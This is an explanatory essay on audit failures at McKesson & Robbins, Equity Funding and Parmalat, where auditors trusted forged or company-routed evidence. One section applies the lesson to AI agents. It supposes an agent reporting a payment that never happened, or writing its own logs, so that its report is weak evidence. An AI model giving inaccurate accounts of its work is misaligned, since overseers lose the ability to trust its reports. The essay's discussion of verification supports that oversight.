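# Audit failures caused by relying on documents supplied by the audited party, and what they teach about checking AI agents

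## Why auditors care where evidence comes from

In a financial audit, accountants who are independent of a company test its financial statements. The company's managers prepare these statements, which set out what it owns, owes and earns. The auditor then publishes an opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly. Investors and lenders who will never see the bank accounts or the warehouse rely on that opinion.

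But most of what the auditor reads comes from the company. In a series of cases from the 1930s to 2020, auditors approved cash, inventory, securities and insurance policies that did not exist, because the audited party supplied the evidence or handled it before the auditors received it. The audited party is whoever made the claim being checked, usually a company, though it can also be a person or an AI agent.

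### What the opinion promises

Auditors promise reasonable assurance, which is less than certainty. Most countries adopt the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) with small local changes, and ISA 500 is the one on evidence. New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) reissued its version, *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence*, in February 2026. Under that standard, an auditor has reasonable assurance after gathering enough evidence, of good enough quality, to reduce the risk of giving the wrong opinion on materially misstated accounts to an "acceptably low level". That level has no set percentage and is a matter of professional judgement.

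Cost is one reason auditors stop there. The American Institute of Accountants argued in October 1939, in the first of its *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948), that an auditor would have to examine every transaction to expose every fraud, at a price most businesses could not reasonably bear. Auditors therefore test samples, and the Institute insisted that they are not insurers or guarantors. Managers and boards are primarily responsible for preventing fraud, as the IAASB (2025) explains in a fact sheet on its revised fraud standard, but auditors must still plan their work to obtain reasonable assurance that the financial statements are free of material misstatement due to fraud.

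Suppose a company reports $50 million in a bank account on 31 December. The auditor checks separately that the account exists, that the money belongs to the company and is not pledged to somebody else, and that the amount is right. Each of these assertions needs its own evidence. The auditor can ask the treasurer, read the bank statement in the treasurer's files, redo the arithmetic that reconciles the statement to the company's books, or write to the bank. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States. Under its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, asking company staff is never sufficient by itself for an assertion that matters. Reading the statement and redoing the arithmetic may also add less than they seem to, since both rely on documents the treasurer supplied.

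### The ranking of evidence

The American and international standards rank evidence by origin in nearly the same words. Under both, evidence is more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source independent of the company, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it is an original document rather than a photocopy, fax or scan. The XRB text also ranks written evidence above oral evidence. Both standards treat internal records as more reliable when the company's controls over them work well, but those controls offer little protection if the person in charge of them is falsifying the records.

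The standard-setters present these as generalisations. An outside source may know nothing about the matter, and an expert whom management has hired may lack objectivity. External evidence is evidence that someone outside the audited party creates and holds. It ranks highly because of that outsider's knowledge and independence, which a letterhead doesn't establish.

Evidence is harder to judge when it originates outside the company but reaches the auditor through it, as when the treasurer forwards a PDF bank statement. The PCAOB now addresses this case in paragraph .10A. The auditor must understand where the company got the electronic information and what happened to it afterwards, and must then either test whether the company modified it or test the controls over receiving and storing it. According to a PCAOB policy statement (2025), the paragraph applies to fiscal years beginning on or after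 15 December 2025, so audits of calendar year 2026 are the first full round under it.

Auditors cannot make up for a bad source by collecting more evidence from it. According to the PCAOB, more evidence of the same type "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence". The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must do further work if something suggests that a document is not authentic.

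On 5 August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed a revised ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, with comments due by 15 December. The Australian standard-setter summarised the changes in the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). Auditors currently have to "consider" the reliability of information, but the proposal would require them to "evaluate" it, with authenticity among the attributes that may count. The proposal would also remove a phrase about "accepting records and documents as genuine" from the guidance in ISA 200, the standard on an auditor's overall objectives. Auditors would still not have to consider the authenticity of every document. The IAASB plans to issue the final text in the last quarter of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026).

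### What a confirmation is

A confirmation is a reply from a third party, given directly to the auditor, about a balance or fact that the audited party has claimed. It sits high in the ranking because it is both external and direct. The PCAOB's *AS 2310*, in force for fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025, sets out the procedure, which for a bank balance runs roughly like this:

1. The auditor, not the company, selects the account and decides what to ask. The request can state the balance and ask the bank to agree or disagree, or it can leave the figure blank for the bank to fill in. A blank form may give better evidence, but fewer recipients bother to answer it.
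2. The auditor picks a confirming party that knows the answer, and checks that the address is right.
3. The auditor sends the request straight to the bank, and the bank replies straight to the auditor. If the reply goes to anyone else, the auditor asks the bank to send it again.
4. The auditor judges whether the reply is reliable and looks into any difference between the bank's figure and the company's.
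5. If no reply comes, the auditor follows up and then turns to other procedures, such as viewing the account directly on the bank's secure website. An answer by telephone counts as no reply.

The confirmation channel is the whole route from choosing the address to receiving the answer, and the auditor has to keep control of all of it.

A weaker form, the negative confirmation, asks the recipient to reply only if the figure is wrong. The PCAOB does not accept negative requests as sufficient on their own, because silence could mean either that the customer agrees with the balance or that the customer does not exist.

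### McKesson & Robbins

Confirming what customers owe became standard practice because of a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, that came to light in December 1938. Its president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had earlier convictions for commercial fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, held hearings and issued a report in December 1940, which is summarized in the SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968). The company's 1937 accounts showed more than $87 million in assets, of which about $19 million was fictitious. The fictitious assets included about $10 million of inventory and $9 million of receivables, the money customers owed, but only $75,000 of cash.

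The invented business was a foreign trade in crude drugs. McKesson supposedly bought the goods from five Canadian suppliers, who kept them in their own warehouses. It then supposedly sold them through an agent, W.W. Smith & Company, and a Montreal banking firm, Manning & Company, supposedly handled the money. One of Musica's brothers ran the offices and mailing addresses of these dummy firms. The auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., saw invoices, shipping advices, contracts, a credit report and monthly statements from Manning. The papers supported one another because the same small group was responsible for them all.

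The auditors did not write to the customers. They testified that they had suggested it to the president, who asked them not to, according to a letter that the American Institute of Accountants (1939) sent to its members. They also thought it unnecessary, since the accounts showed large collections after the year end and W.W. Smith had guaranteed the accounts against losses of up to $900,000. The auditors did receive confirmations from the five suppliers of the stock they were holding, posted directly to the auditors' offices, but these appear to have been forged.

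So a direct reply failed in the same case that made direct replies compulsory, because the suppliers were fronts and a letter to one of them was in effect a letter to the forgers. The customers, however, were real foreign firms that, by the SEC's account, had done no business of this type with McKesson. Anyone at those firms who received a request would have had no reason to back up the story.

Price, Waterhouse & Co. argued that nobody could expect an ordinary audit to detect a conspiracy led by the president, with helpers inside and outside the company, and that such cases were too rare to justify the cost of guarding against them. The SEC accepted part of this defence. It found that the firm's procedures had substantially conformed to what the profession then treated as mandatory, but that the firm had not carried them out with enough vigilance and curiosity. It rejected the suggestion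 that only a check of every transaction would have exposed the fraud, because the same staff would have gone through "a larger volume of the same kinds of fictitious documents".

The profession had already changed its rules in 1939, when the American Institute of Accountants made attending the company's stock count and writing to debtors to confirm receivables part of generally accepted procedure. Both steps had been optional, and auditors were now expected to take them wherever they were practicable and the sums were significant. A similar rule for cash came much later. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2023) lists a duty to confirm cash, or to see it directly at the source, as a new requirement, although many of the larger firms already recommended or required this in their own methods.

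### Putting numbers on the ranking

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiply the odds on the claim before seeing the evidence by this ratio, and the result is the odds afterwards:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

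The figures in this example are hypothetical. An auditor is 90% sure that a company's cash exists, which is odds of 9 to 1. The company then produces a bank statement showing the balance. Such a statement turns up 98% of the time when the cash exists, and 95% of the time when it doesn't and somebody at the company is willing to forge one. The statement therefore multiplies the odds by 98 ÷ 95, or about 1.03, and raises the auditor's belief from 90% to about 90.3%. Suppose instead that the bank replies directly to the auditor, and that a reply confirming the balance arrives in 98% of cases where the cash exists and 2% of cases where it doesn't. That reply multiplies the original odds by 49, to 441 to 1, and raises the auditor's belief to about 99.8%.

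Even a flawless bank statement barely changes the auditor's belief, because the company would have supplied one whether or not its claim was true. Ten such documents, on the generous assumption that they are independent, would raise that belief only to about 92.5%, and it would take around 125 to match the single reply from the bank. These figures illustrate the SEC's point about fictitious paper.

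The bank's reply is strong evidence almost entirely because the chance of a false one is only 2%. If the forger can choose the address to which the request goes, a false reply becomes as easy to produce as a false statement. The 2% then rises to about 95%, and the auditor's confidence falls back to 90.3%. McKesson's supplier confirmations had this weakness. The 95% is also an assumption, because it supposes that the company is willing to forge documents. A company that had merely made a mistake would seldom have a matching bank statement to show.

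### The same question for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment system. When it finishes, it usually reports what it did, which puts the person who set the task in the auditor's position. Suppose the task was to pay a supplier's invoice. The agent's message that the payment went through is about as reliable as the treasurer's word, and a log file that the agent wrote itself resembles the bank statement from the treasurer's files. The payment processor's ledger is the system of record, meaning the authoritative record of whether the payment was made. If the agent can't create or edit entries there except by actually paying, an entry is strong evidence of a payment. Even an honest agent can misread an error page and report a payment that never happened, so the person needs to know how often the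 same report or log would have appeared without a payment.

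## Equity Funding, 1964–1973: records made on request and confirmations sent to false addresses

The executives of Equity Funding Corporation of America, a Los Angeles seller of life insurance and mutual funds, put false entries in the ledger and made supporting papers only when an auditor asked for them. When the auditors wanted to write to outsiders to confirm records, the company's staff changed the addresses. The executives mostly did without the kind of dummy firms that the McKesson forgers had used to answer auditors' letters. The fraud ran for about nine years, until the company filed for bankruptcy in April 1973.

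The main account of how Equity Funding deceived its auditors is the *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975), from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The AICPA, which had rewritten the rules after McKesson under an earlier name, asked a committee of five whether auditing standards should change again. The committee worked mainly from the bankruptcy trustee's reports and from interviews, and did not investigate what the auditors had done or whether they were at fault.

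### The business and the two frauds

A customer of Equity Funding bought mutual fund shares, say $1,000 worth, pledged them as security for a $400 loan, and used the loan to pay the first year's premium on a life insurance policy. The customer repeated this every year, hoping the shares would gain more than the loans cost in interest. After ten years, the customer sold enough shares to repay the loans and kept the rest (Robertson, *Those daring young con men of equity funding*, *Fortune*, 1973). Equity Funding earned commissions on the sales and counted the loans as assets. One subsidiary sold the insurance and kept the loan records. Another, Equity Funding Life Insurance Company, issued most of the policies after the group bought it in late 1967.

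The loan fraud began as early as 1964, the year the company first sold shares to the public. Staff inflated the total for customer loans in the general ledger and increased commission income to match. Grosman (1976), the partner in charge of the audit that followed the collapse, wrote in *How to audit a known fraud* that this took one accounting entry a month or a quarter. Staff rarely invented individual loans to support the total. By the end of 1972, about $61 million of the loans, or 61%, did not exist.

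The AICPA dates the insurance fraud from 1969, though Robertson put its start in 1970. Staff recorded policies that nobody had bought. These brought in real cash because the life company sold most of its policies to reinsurers, which are other insurers that pay a sum up front and take over the future claims and most of the future premiums. The reinsurers paid Equity Funding about 180% of the first year's premium, but this included the premium itself, which the life company was entitled to keep, so they handed over only about 80% in cash. The life company booked that cash as income.

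A year later, the reinsurer expected about 90% of each renewal premium, but an invented policyholder never paid one. Suppose staff invent policies with first-year premiums of $1 million. The reinsurers send $800,000, and the company spends it. In the second year, if 85% of the policies supposedly continue (the rate the company often guaranteed), the company owes the reinsurers 0.9 × 0.85 × $1 million, or $765,000. New inventions bring in 80 cents per dollar of premium, so it needs another $956,000 of fictitious premiums to raise that sum. In the third year it owes money on both batches and, if no more of the first batch supposedly lapse, needs about $1.87 million more. From then on the new inventions roughly double every year. An insurance accountant made a fuller calculation for Robertson, also starting from $1 million. In it, the company needed $250 million of invented insurance cover by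 the fifth year, and more than $3.7 billion of new inventions in the tenth year alone.

The loan subsidiary's invented commissions never matched the life company's invented policies in kind or amount, so the accounts between the group's companies would not balance. At the end of 1972, the life company's books showed $24 million due from its parent. Staff cleared the debt by recording a transfer of $24 million in bonds that did not exist.

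By then the life company was reporting $3.2 billion of life insurance in force, of which about $2.1 billion was fictitious. A year earlier the figures had been $2.2 billion and $1.3 billion. The AICPA's summary of the trustee's accounts showed $143.4 million of fictitious or fraudulently inflated assets at the date of bankruptcy. The loans made up $62.3 million of this, and the parent's stake in the life company another $35.4 million. The total was nearly twice the roughly $75 million that, according to Robertson, Equity Funding claimed to have earned in its entire history.

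### Files and lists

When auditors picked an invented policy for testing, staff at the life company forged a policy, an application and a medical report, or handed over the papers of a genuine policy that had lapsed. Towards the end, the company had a small office a couple of miles from headquarters where a few young women made up files. Robertson thought they did not understand what the work was for. Other staff made the totals look ordinary by paying state premium taxes on the invented policies and recording some of their supposed holders as dead. In 1972 they rebuilt the year's journals on the computer so that the false sales would not all fall in one month.

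An outside firm came close to finding the false policies in 1971. Peat, Marwick, Mitchell was checking the policies for one of the reinsurers, and more than 20% of its sample had something wrong, including missing files. The obvious next step was to write to the policyholders, but Fred Levin, the executive in charge of insurance, never allowed auditors to do this, on the ground that it would upset the salesmen. The accountants sent 66 letters to the salesmen instead and got back 49 confirmations and a few denials. These replies were not independent evidence, because the salesmen belonged to the organisation whose claims the accountants were checking. One participant in the fraud believed that head office had told the branches to confirm everything and send the forms back. When the accountants returned later that year, the company's officials were too busy to help them, and they left for good.

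Staff falsified the loan records differently, because the auditors needed a list of individual loans that added up to the total in the ledger. For the 1969 audit, staff printed a total $2 million larger than the sum of the lines above it, and for 1970 the excess was $10 million. For 1972, they had the computer repeat the genuine loans until the lines added up to the total, which turned about 20,000 programs into 50,000.

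They left the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number off the list. The remaining three digits allowed only a thousand possible numbers, so each would have appeared about twenty times in an honest list of 20,000 loans, and repeats did not reveal the fraud. Every line also corresponded to a genuine file containing a promissory note signed by a real borrower. When an auditor picked the same loan twice, staff brought out the file of another loan with the same balance and the same last three digits, or forged one.

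### Letters to the wrong people

The auditors also asked borrowers to confirm a sample of 2,000 loans. Someone at the company ran the sample back through the computer to recover the names and find the repeats. The requests for the other loans could go to real borrowers. Staff addressed the requests for the repeats to colleagues and friends, whom they had told how to answer. Robertson heard that some of the names came from the guest list for an executive's wedding.

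The large sample of two thousand made no difference because the company had supplied the list the auditors sampled from and then chose where the letters went. A sample of ten, with names and addresses from a source the company could not alter, would have been a harder test.

The conspirators claimed that American National Bank and Trust in Chicago was holding the $24 million of bonds. They rented space at another Chicago address under the name "American National Trust" and occasionally posted letters to that address under the name "American National Bank", so that postal workers would get used to delivering the bank's mail there. During the 1972 audit, they gave the auditors a printout of the bonds. The auditors asked for direct confirmation from the bank. Someone at the company prepared the request, addressed it to the false office and gave it to the auditors to post.

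An officer of Equity Funding flew to Chicago to collect the auditors' bank confirmation request at a false address. For several days nothing came, and the conspirators feared that the post office had delivered the letter to the real bank, but the auditors had forgotten to post it. When it arrived, the officer apparently signed it and sent it back to the auditors in Los Angeles.

The auditors mailed the request themselves and received the reply directly, but the false address alone made the reply useless as evidence. The AICPA's committee said that checking the address was already a customary part of the procedure, and American rules now explicitly require it.

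The group had bought Bishops Bank in 1969, so in one instance the conspirators did not need a false address. In 1970 the bank sent $2 million to the loan subsidiary, which recorded the money as a first payment from Estudios, a Panamanian company that Equity Funding secretly controlled and that supposedly owed the subsidiary $18 million. The subsidiary then sent the $2 million back to Bishops and recorded this as a purchase of commercial paper (short-term corporate debt) from a Yugoslav textile firm. Bishops apparently supplied a false notice that it was holding the paper for safekeeping.

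A letter to Bishops would have reached a real bank at its real address. The AICPA's committee judged that the answer would still not have been adequate evidence, because a custodian that the audited party owns is not independent of it. Asking to see the paper might not have helped either. Bishops traded in that firm's debt and could have shown the auditors $2 million of it that belonged to somebody else. (Independent banks have misled auditors too, but Bishops did not even have independence.)

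### What the computer did

The AICPA's committee called Equity Funding a "computer-assisted fraud", where the press had called it a computer fraud, because people had made the main false entries by hand, as they could have done in any ledger, and then used the computer to produce the detail that hid them. Staff from outside the data-processing department who had access to the equipment and files did much of this. The committee thought an auditor with no knowledge of computers could have uncovered the fraud.

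Grosman agreed, and pointed out that the loan fraud had run until at least 1969 without a computer. Flory and Cooper (1976), in *Equity Funding*, gave the computer a larger role. By their account, secret codes marked the sham policies on the magnetic tapes, and special programs could leave them out of a printout. Both descriptions are compatible with the committee's label. No one needed a computer to invent a $10 million loan balance, but having one made it easy to produce evidence for the balance once an auditor asked. Clerks would have taken a very long time to type 50,000 lines or trace 2,000 sampled loans back to their borrowers.

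Few firms changed their methods straight away. In November 1973 Flory and Cooper asked 500 accounting firms and practitioners whether the case had altered how they audited computerised accounts. Of the 105 that gave usable answers, 3% had made formal changes and 42% had only commented on it informally among staff.

### How the fraud came out

Ronald Secrist, an officer at one of the company's insurance subsidiaries, exposed the fraud after the company dismissed him in February 1973. In early March he told the New York insurance department and Raymond Dirks, an analyst of insurance shares, what he knew. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983) recounts what followed. Dirks went to Los Angeles and interviewed people at the company. Senior managers denied the fraud, but some employees backed Secrist's account. Dirks told investors and the auditors what he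 had heard. The shares fell from $26 to below $15 in two weeks, and the New York Stock Exchange halted trading on 27 March. The SEC later censured Dirks for passing on inside information, but the Court overturned the finding against him.

Regulators were in no better position than the auditors. The SEC had looked into a tip about misstated assets in late 1971. According to its chairman, Garrett (1973), in *Statement of the Honorable Ray Garrett, Jr*, SEC staff questioned the company's present and former financial officers and accountants, who reported nothing improper. A staff memorandum attached to the statement adds that at least one of them had withheld what he knew and had apparently tried to use it to extort money from the management. The SEC telephoned the auditors in March 1973 but learned nothing that confirmed the rumours. Examiners from Illinois and California spent up to two and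 a half weeks at the company's offices but had found no false policies by 30 March, and a California official later said, "We had nothing but stories."

That same afternoon, Robertson reported, the Illinois examiners visited the real American National Bank in Chicago and learned that the bonds had never been there. This was their first hard evidence after weeks of examining the company's records. The auditors, by then Seidman & Seidman, telephoned people listed as policyholders in some suspicious batches. They reached 35 people, six of whom had the policies they were supposed to have.

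### The auditors on trial

On 20 May 1975 a federal jury in California convicted three auditors of securities fraud and of making false statements in official filings. All three came from Wolfson, Weiner, Ratoff and Lapin, the small firm that had audited the parent company since 1961 and merged into Seidman & Seidman in early 1972. Julian Weiner was the partner in charge. Marvin Lichtig had supervised the fieldwork until he became an officer of Equity Funding, and Solomon Block then took over.

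They argued that the company's officers had deceived them too, according to the Ninth Circuit's judgment on their appeal, *United States of America v. Julian S. H. Weiner* (1978). They said they might have been negligent or shown poor judgement, but that nobody had proved they took part in a crime. The trial judge accepted some of this. He thought they had been victims of the fraud "for some period of time", but that they must later have learned of it and then helped it along. The appeal judges found enough evidence to support the convictions.

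Much of that evidence came from company officers who had pleaded guilty. The most important was the controller, Samuel Lowell, whose credibility the defence attacked. Lowell testified that he had several confirmations fabricated at Weiner's request. He also said that Block had pointed out the unlikely postmarks on some of the envelopes, and that he had offered Block a trip to Rome in return for his cooperation. The case also drew on testimony from Frank West, a more junior auditor on the job, who said that he and his colleagues had questioned one of the largest entries and that Block, citing Weiner, had let it stand. Accountants who examined the books after the collapse found that many entries had no support at all, so any real attempt to verify them would have failed.

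### Would customary procedures have caught it?

The AICPA's committee concluded that customary audit procedures, properly applied, would have given reasonable assurance of detecting the fraud, and it recommended almost no changes to those procedures.

The evidence on the loans supports this. The first procedure on the committee's list was for auditors to prepare, under their own control, a list of the loans with names and full account numbers, and to compare its total with the ledger. Grosman's team found $108 million in the ledger and $43 million in the detailed computer file. They needed much more work to be sure the file was complete, but a gap of that size would have given any auditor reason to keep going. West had found a smaller gap during the 1970 audit. He added up a few pages of the loan list, extrapolated to the whole list and got a figure far below the printed total, which was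 how the extra $10 million came to light. Company staff then made up a reconciliation and gave it to Block, West's superior, who accepted it and asked no more about the gap.

The bonds are an equally clear case, since one visit to the right building settled the matter.

The committee's conclusion is weaker for the policies, which were the largest part of the fraud by face value. The customary test was to trace a sample of policies to the premiums collected on them. Auditors could not do this from the life company's own books, because premiums arrived from its sister company in lump sums, so they would have had to test the sister company's records as well. Haskins & Sells audited the life company from 1968 to 1971 and had nobody among the three convicted. It took the premium income from the parent as the best proof that the policyholders existed. The firm also said that it had always obtained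 its own confirmations of the assets held at banks. These may have been truthful, since Equity Funding seems to have moved borrowed money into the life company at the year end.

Writing to policyholders would have been a better test, but it was not customary. Auditors expect a dishonest insurer to hide what it owes, and each policy is a liability, so they had seen little reason to check for fake policies. The committee recommended that the AICPA consider whether its guide for life insurance audits needed clarifying on this point. It also conceded that customary procedures might have failed to detect the frauds involving Estudios, a similar shell company in Liechtenstein, and the commercial paper at Bishops Bank.

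The words "properly applied" also make the committee's conclusion hard to test. Whenever an audit misses a fraud, someone can say that the auditors applied the procedures badly, and the committee had not examined what these auditors did. Two of its five members opposed publishing the report while lawsuits were pending, partly because readers might take the lack of recommended changes to mean that the audits had been deficient. The trial makes the parent company's audits a poor test in any case, because auditors who order false confirmations are not applying any procedure. West's arithmetic supports the committee's conclusion better than the committee's own reasoning does, because an auditor actually did the calculation at the time and found something.

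### Why checking must stop somewhere

The committee also argued that in any audit, an auditor with no reason for suspicion must at some point accept a document as genuine, and must use professional judgement to decide when. An auditor who receives a customer's letter confirming a debt could go on to inspect the customer's own books or ask the customer's auditor for a certificate. The auditor could also check that whoever signed the letter had authority to sign, and then check the authority of the person who vouched for that. Each step adds some confidence and some cost, but none brings certainty.

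Grosman's own audit supports this. His team knew there had been a fraud and had up to 70 people working. They wrote to every policyholder on the life company's files, which took three or four months, and many people with valid policies never answered. Banks took months to reply to questions about documents, and other outsiders refused to help because they were afraid of being sued. The team issued its report in February 1974 with many questions still open.

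But the argument shows only that some check has to be last. It would equally excuse an auditor who stopped after reading the company's own list of loans. The possible next checks also differed greatly in value. One more file from the life company would have had a likelihood ratio close to 1, since staff could forge it by the time the auditor needed it. Looking up the address of a Chicago bank would have taken a few minutes and might have exposed $24 million of invented bonds. The committee's defence of stopping does not cover that omission, because by the committee's own account the address check belonged before the stopping point.

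An auditor's permission to stop checking also depends on having no reason for suspicion. The Ninth Circuit quoted an earlier ruling, according to which the usual principles assume an honestly run company, and an accountant with reason to doubt this faces "an entirely different situation". By the 1970 audit, West had found $10 million missing from the loan list and, if Lowell told the truth, Block had noticed that the postmarks were wrong.

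## Parmalat, 2002–2003: the forged Bank of America letter

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, used a forged Bank of America letter, dated 6 March 2003, to show that a subsidiary called Bonlat held some €3.95 billion ($4.9 billion) in cash and securities. That was about two hundred times the $24 million of bonds that the Equity Funding conspirators had supported with a false reply. Bonlat's auditor, Grant Thornton, accepted the letter for the 2002 accounts. Nine months later Grant Thornton wrote to the bank, which replied that Bonlat had no account there.

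### Why Bonlat needed a bank account

Parmalat sold long-life milk in about thirty countries. It had borrowed heavily to expand, and by the mid-1990s it was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in South America. Lewis Kaplan, the federal judge in New York who heard many of the American lawsuits, set out the investors' version of events in *In re Parmalat Securities Litigation* (2009). In their account, the founder, Calisto Tanzi, was also diverting company money to his family, and Parmalat could keep borrowing only while it looked healthy.

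Parmalat used Bonlat, a finance company in the Cayman Islands, to make itself look healthy. In *Corporate Governance Failures*, Storelli pieced the method together from executives' testimony. Parmalat recorded fictitious sales to Bonlat, which gave Parmalat an asset and Bonlat a debt. Because Bonlat's accounts were part of the group's, Bonlat needed assets to set against the debt, so staff forged papers for deals with outsiders. Those deals should have brought in money, so Bonlat needed a bank account to hold it. The finance chief, Fausto Tonna, said they had picked Bank of America at random.

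One of the invented deals was a sale of 300,000 tons of powdered milk to Cuba for $620 million. According to the investors' complaint, a Chilean subsidiary had a real contract with the same Cuban importer for 7,000 to 8,000 tons a year. At that rate, the invented sale was about forty years' supply, which an auditor could have noticed without writing to any bank.

The group's published accounts were also odd, because its debt and its cash kept growing together. According to the *Relazione per l'anno 2003* (2004), the annual report of the Italian markets regulator, Consob, reported debt rose from €2.5 billion at the end of 1997 to €6 billion by September 2003, while reported liquid assets rose from €1.5 billion to €3.7 billion. The accountants who examined the books after the collapse found €14.5 billion of debt and almost no cash. When Consob asked why a company with so much money kept borrowing,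 Parmalat answered that the cash supported its expansion and earned more than the bonds cost (Di Staso, *Il caso Parmalat*, 2004).

Consob counted 90 analysts' studies of Parmalat in 2003, of which 70 recommended buying or holding the shares. These studies added little evidence that the cash existed, because the analysts worked from accounts the auditors had already approved.

### The letter and how it reached the auditor

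Tonna described making the false account with a scanner, a computer and a printer. Just Food, citing the newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*, reported that the scanner had reproduced the bank's logo. According to *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*, the SEC's summary of its fraud complaint against the company, Bonlat's auditors certified the 2002 accounts based on this false confirmation. The invented money then passed from Bonlat's books into the group's accounts.

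It remains unclear who asked for the letter, where any request was sent, and who delivered the letter to Grant Thornton or how. The SEC calls the document a confirmation and Consob calls it an attestation, but neither gives these details.

Other accounts differ, and none of them is a court or regulatory finding:

- Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole* reported only that Grant Thornton had "obtained" the document at the time of the audit.
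- The CFO's *Parmalat* reported that, according to Italian prosecutors, the forged bank documents were "sent to auditors".
- A teaching text from the University of Toronto Mississauga has Tonna faxing fake documents to the auditors.
- In ICMR's *PARMALAT How the Milk Spilled*, a business-school case study, Grant Thornton says that the subsidiary had shown it the letter.

Investors also alleged that Grant Thornton had failed "on at least eight occasions" to send confirmation requests to third parties when auditing Parmalat's subsidiaries, according to The Independent's *'Immense chasm of debts' at Parmalat travel firm*. The allegation concerns the subsidiaries in general and doesn't establish what happened with this letter.

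The letter was nearly worthless as evidence, whether Parmalat handed it over or faxed it, or Grant Thornton requested it from an address that Parmalat supplied. In the first case, Grant Thornton had only a company document, which ranks well below a confirmation. In the second, it made the same mistake as Equity Funding's auditors.

### How the fraud came apart

Parmalat announced a new bond issue in February 2003 and withdrew it a day later, after investors reacted badly. It then complained to Consob that speculators were manipulating its shares. Consob investigated and found no manipulation.

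From July to October, Consob sent nine formal requests for information to Parmalat's directors, its board of statutory auditors (an internal supervisory body) and Deloitte & Touche, the group's main auditor. It sent two more to the audit firms under a separate power. The answers gradually showed that offshore finance companies held most of the group's liquid assets, and that Bonlat was the most important of them. They also revealed about €500 million in Epicurum, a Cayman Islands fund not listed on any regulated market.

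Parmalat promised to turn its Epicurum investment into cash by 4 December but could not. It then had trouble repaying a €150 million bond, which was about 4% of the money it supposedly had at Bank of America. According to the SEC, Tanzi and his son met a New York private equity firm on 9 December about a possible buyout. When one of the firm's representatives remarked on how much cash the accounts showed, the son replied that the cash was not there and that Parmalat had only €500 million.

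Under pressure from Consob, Grant Thornton asked Bank of America about the account. The bank replied that it had "no current account relationship" with Bonlat and that the letter of 6 March was false. Storelli describes the reply as a three-line fax.

Sources disagree about the date of that fax. Taipei Times (2003) reported Parmalat's statement that the bank had told Grant Thornton on Wednesday (17 December). Consob writes that the truth emerged on 18 December and that it alerted prosecutors on 19 December, the day Parmalat told the public. Storelli dates the fax to 9 December in one place, citing an Italian newspaper article from a year later, but elsewhere says Grant Thornton made its request on 19 December.

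The later date can't be right, because Parmalat had the answer by then. A fax on 9 December would mean Grant Thornton kept the news to itself for more than a week, but the firm said it told Consob and the prosecutors immediately. The most likely date is 17 December, which fits the company's statement and the regulator's chronology. The meeting in New York also took place on 9 December, which may be how the fax came to be given the earlier date, though this is a guess.

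Consob's chairman, Lamberto Cardia, told parliament that the regulator had intervened 75 times and that nobody could have done more, as Rossi (2004) reported in the newspaper *l'Unità*. Consob's questions did force the issue by narrowing the problem from the whole group's finances to one account at one bank. But the requests described in its report, from July to November, all went to Parmalat's own directors and statutory auditors or to its audit firms, so for five months the regulator depended on much the same sources as investors. Consob argued in the report that false accounts approved by an auditor had obscured the warning signs, and that its own powers to inspect and obtain information were limited.

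### Two auditors for one group

Grant Thornton had been Parmalat's main auditor since 1990. In 1999 Italian law required a change, and Deloitte took over the audit of the group. Grant Thornton kept auditing several offshore subsidiaries, including Bonlat. Deloitte's opinion on the group's consolidated accounts, which included Bonlat's, therefore covered the €3.95 billion, although Grant Thornton had accepted the evidence for it.

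A group auditor may reasonably use another firm's work, and dividing the work would be pointless if Deloitte had to repeat all of it. But Grant Thornton's approval of Bonlat's accounts depended on the letter. If Grant Thornton would have approved them on the strength of a forgery, its approval gave Deloitte almost no evidence that the cash existed. Deloitte also had good reason to check this account in particular, because by Storelli's figures it made up €3.9 billion of the €4.2 billion in cash and equivalents that the whole group declared. Deloitte could have asked Grant Thornton how the confirmation had arrived, or checked more than 90% of the group's declared cash by writing one letter directly to the bank.

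The investors alleged that Parmalat had arranged the division to hide the fictitious deals. As Kaplan summarised their account, Parmalat and Grant Thornton's Italian firm feared that a new auditor would find the deals, so they moved them to Bonlat, where Grant Thornton would continue to audit them. The allegation drew on what Tonna told Italian authorities in December 2003. If the allegation is true, Parmalat both supplied the false evidence and chose which auditor would see it.

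Deloitte's offices abroad had questioned other parts of the business. According to Time's *How It All Went So Sour*, Esteban Pedro Villar, a partner in Buenos Aires, filed an internal warning about the Latin American operations in late 1999 and sent Parmalat many questions. Tonna called them "offensive and ridiculous" in a fax to Adolfo Mamoli, the Deloitte partner in Milan, and ended Deloitte's work for the company in Argentina. Deloitte certified the accounts, and Mamoli told Villar to contact him first in future.

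In Brazil, Wanderley Olivetti objected to the local accounts so strongly that the matter reached Deloitte's chief executive in New York. Deloitte overrode his objections, and he later left the Parmalat audit. In a report dated 28 March 2003, Deloitte's Maltese office questioned a $7 billion transfer between group companies, which was later shown to be fictitious. Parmalat approved its 2002 accounts the same day.

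Deloitte maintained that it had behaved properly. It said that firms often move auditors between clients, and that the investigation of Parmalat began only after its Italian firm drew attention to irregularities in October 2003. Consob dates its own intensified enquiries from July, so Deloitte's claim to have started the investigation is too strong. But at the end of October Deloitte did refuse to certify the Epicurum investment because it lacked information, and this helped draw attention to the offshore companies. These points don't explain why Deloitte had accepted the much larger bank balance a few months earlier.

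### The auditors' defence

Lorenzo Penca, head of Grant Thornton's Italian firm, said, "If anything, it was we who were victims of grave fraud," the Taipei Times reported. The firm said it had only carried out audits, had never helped design anything that would hide Parmalat's true position, and had reported the bank's denial at once.

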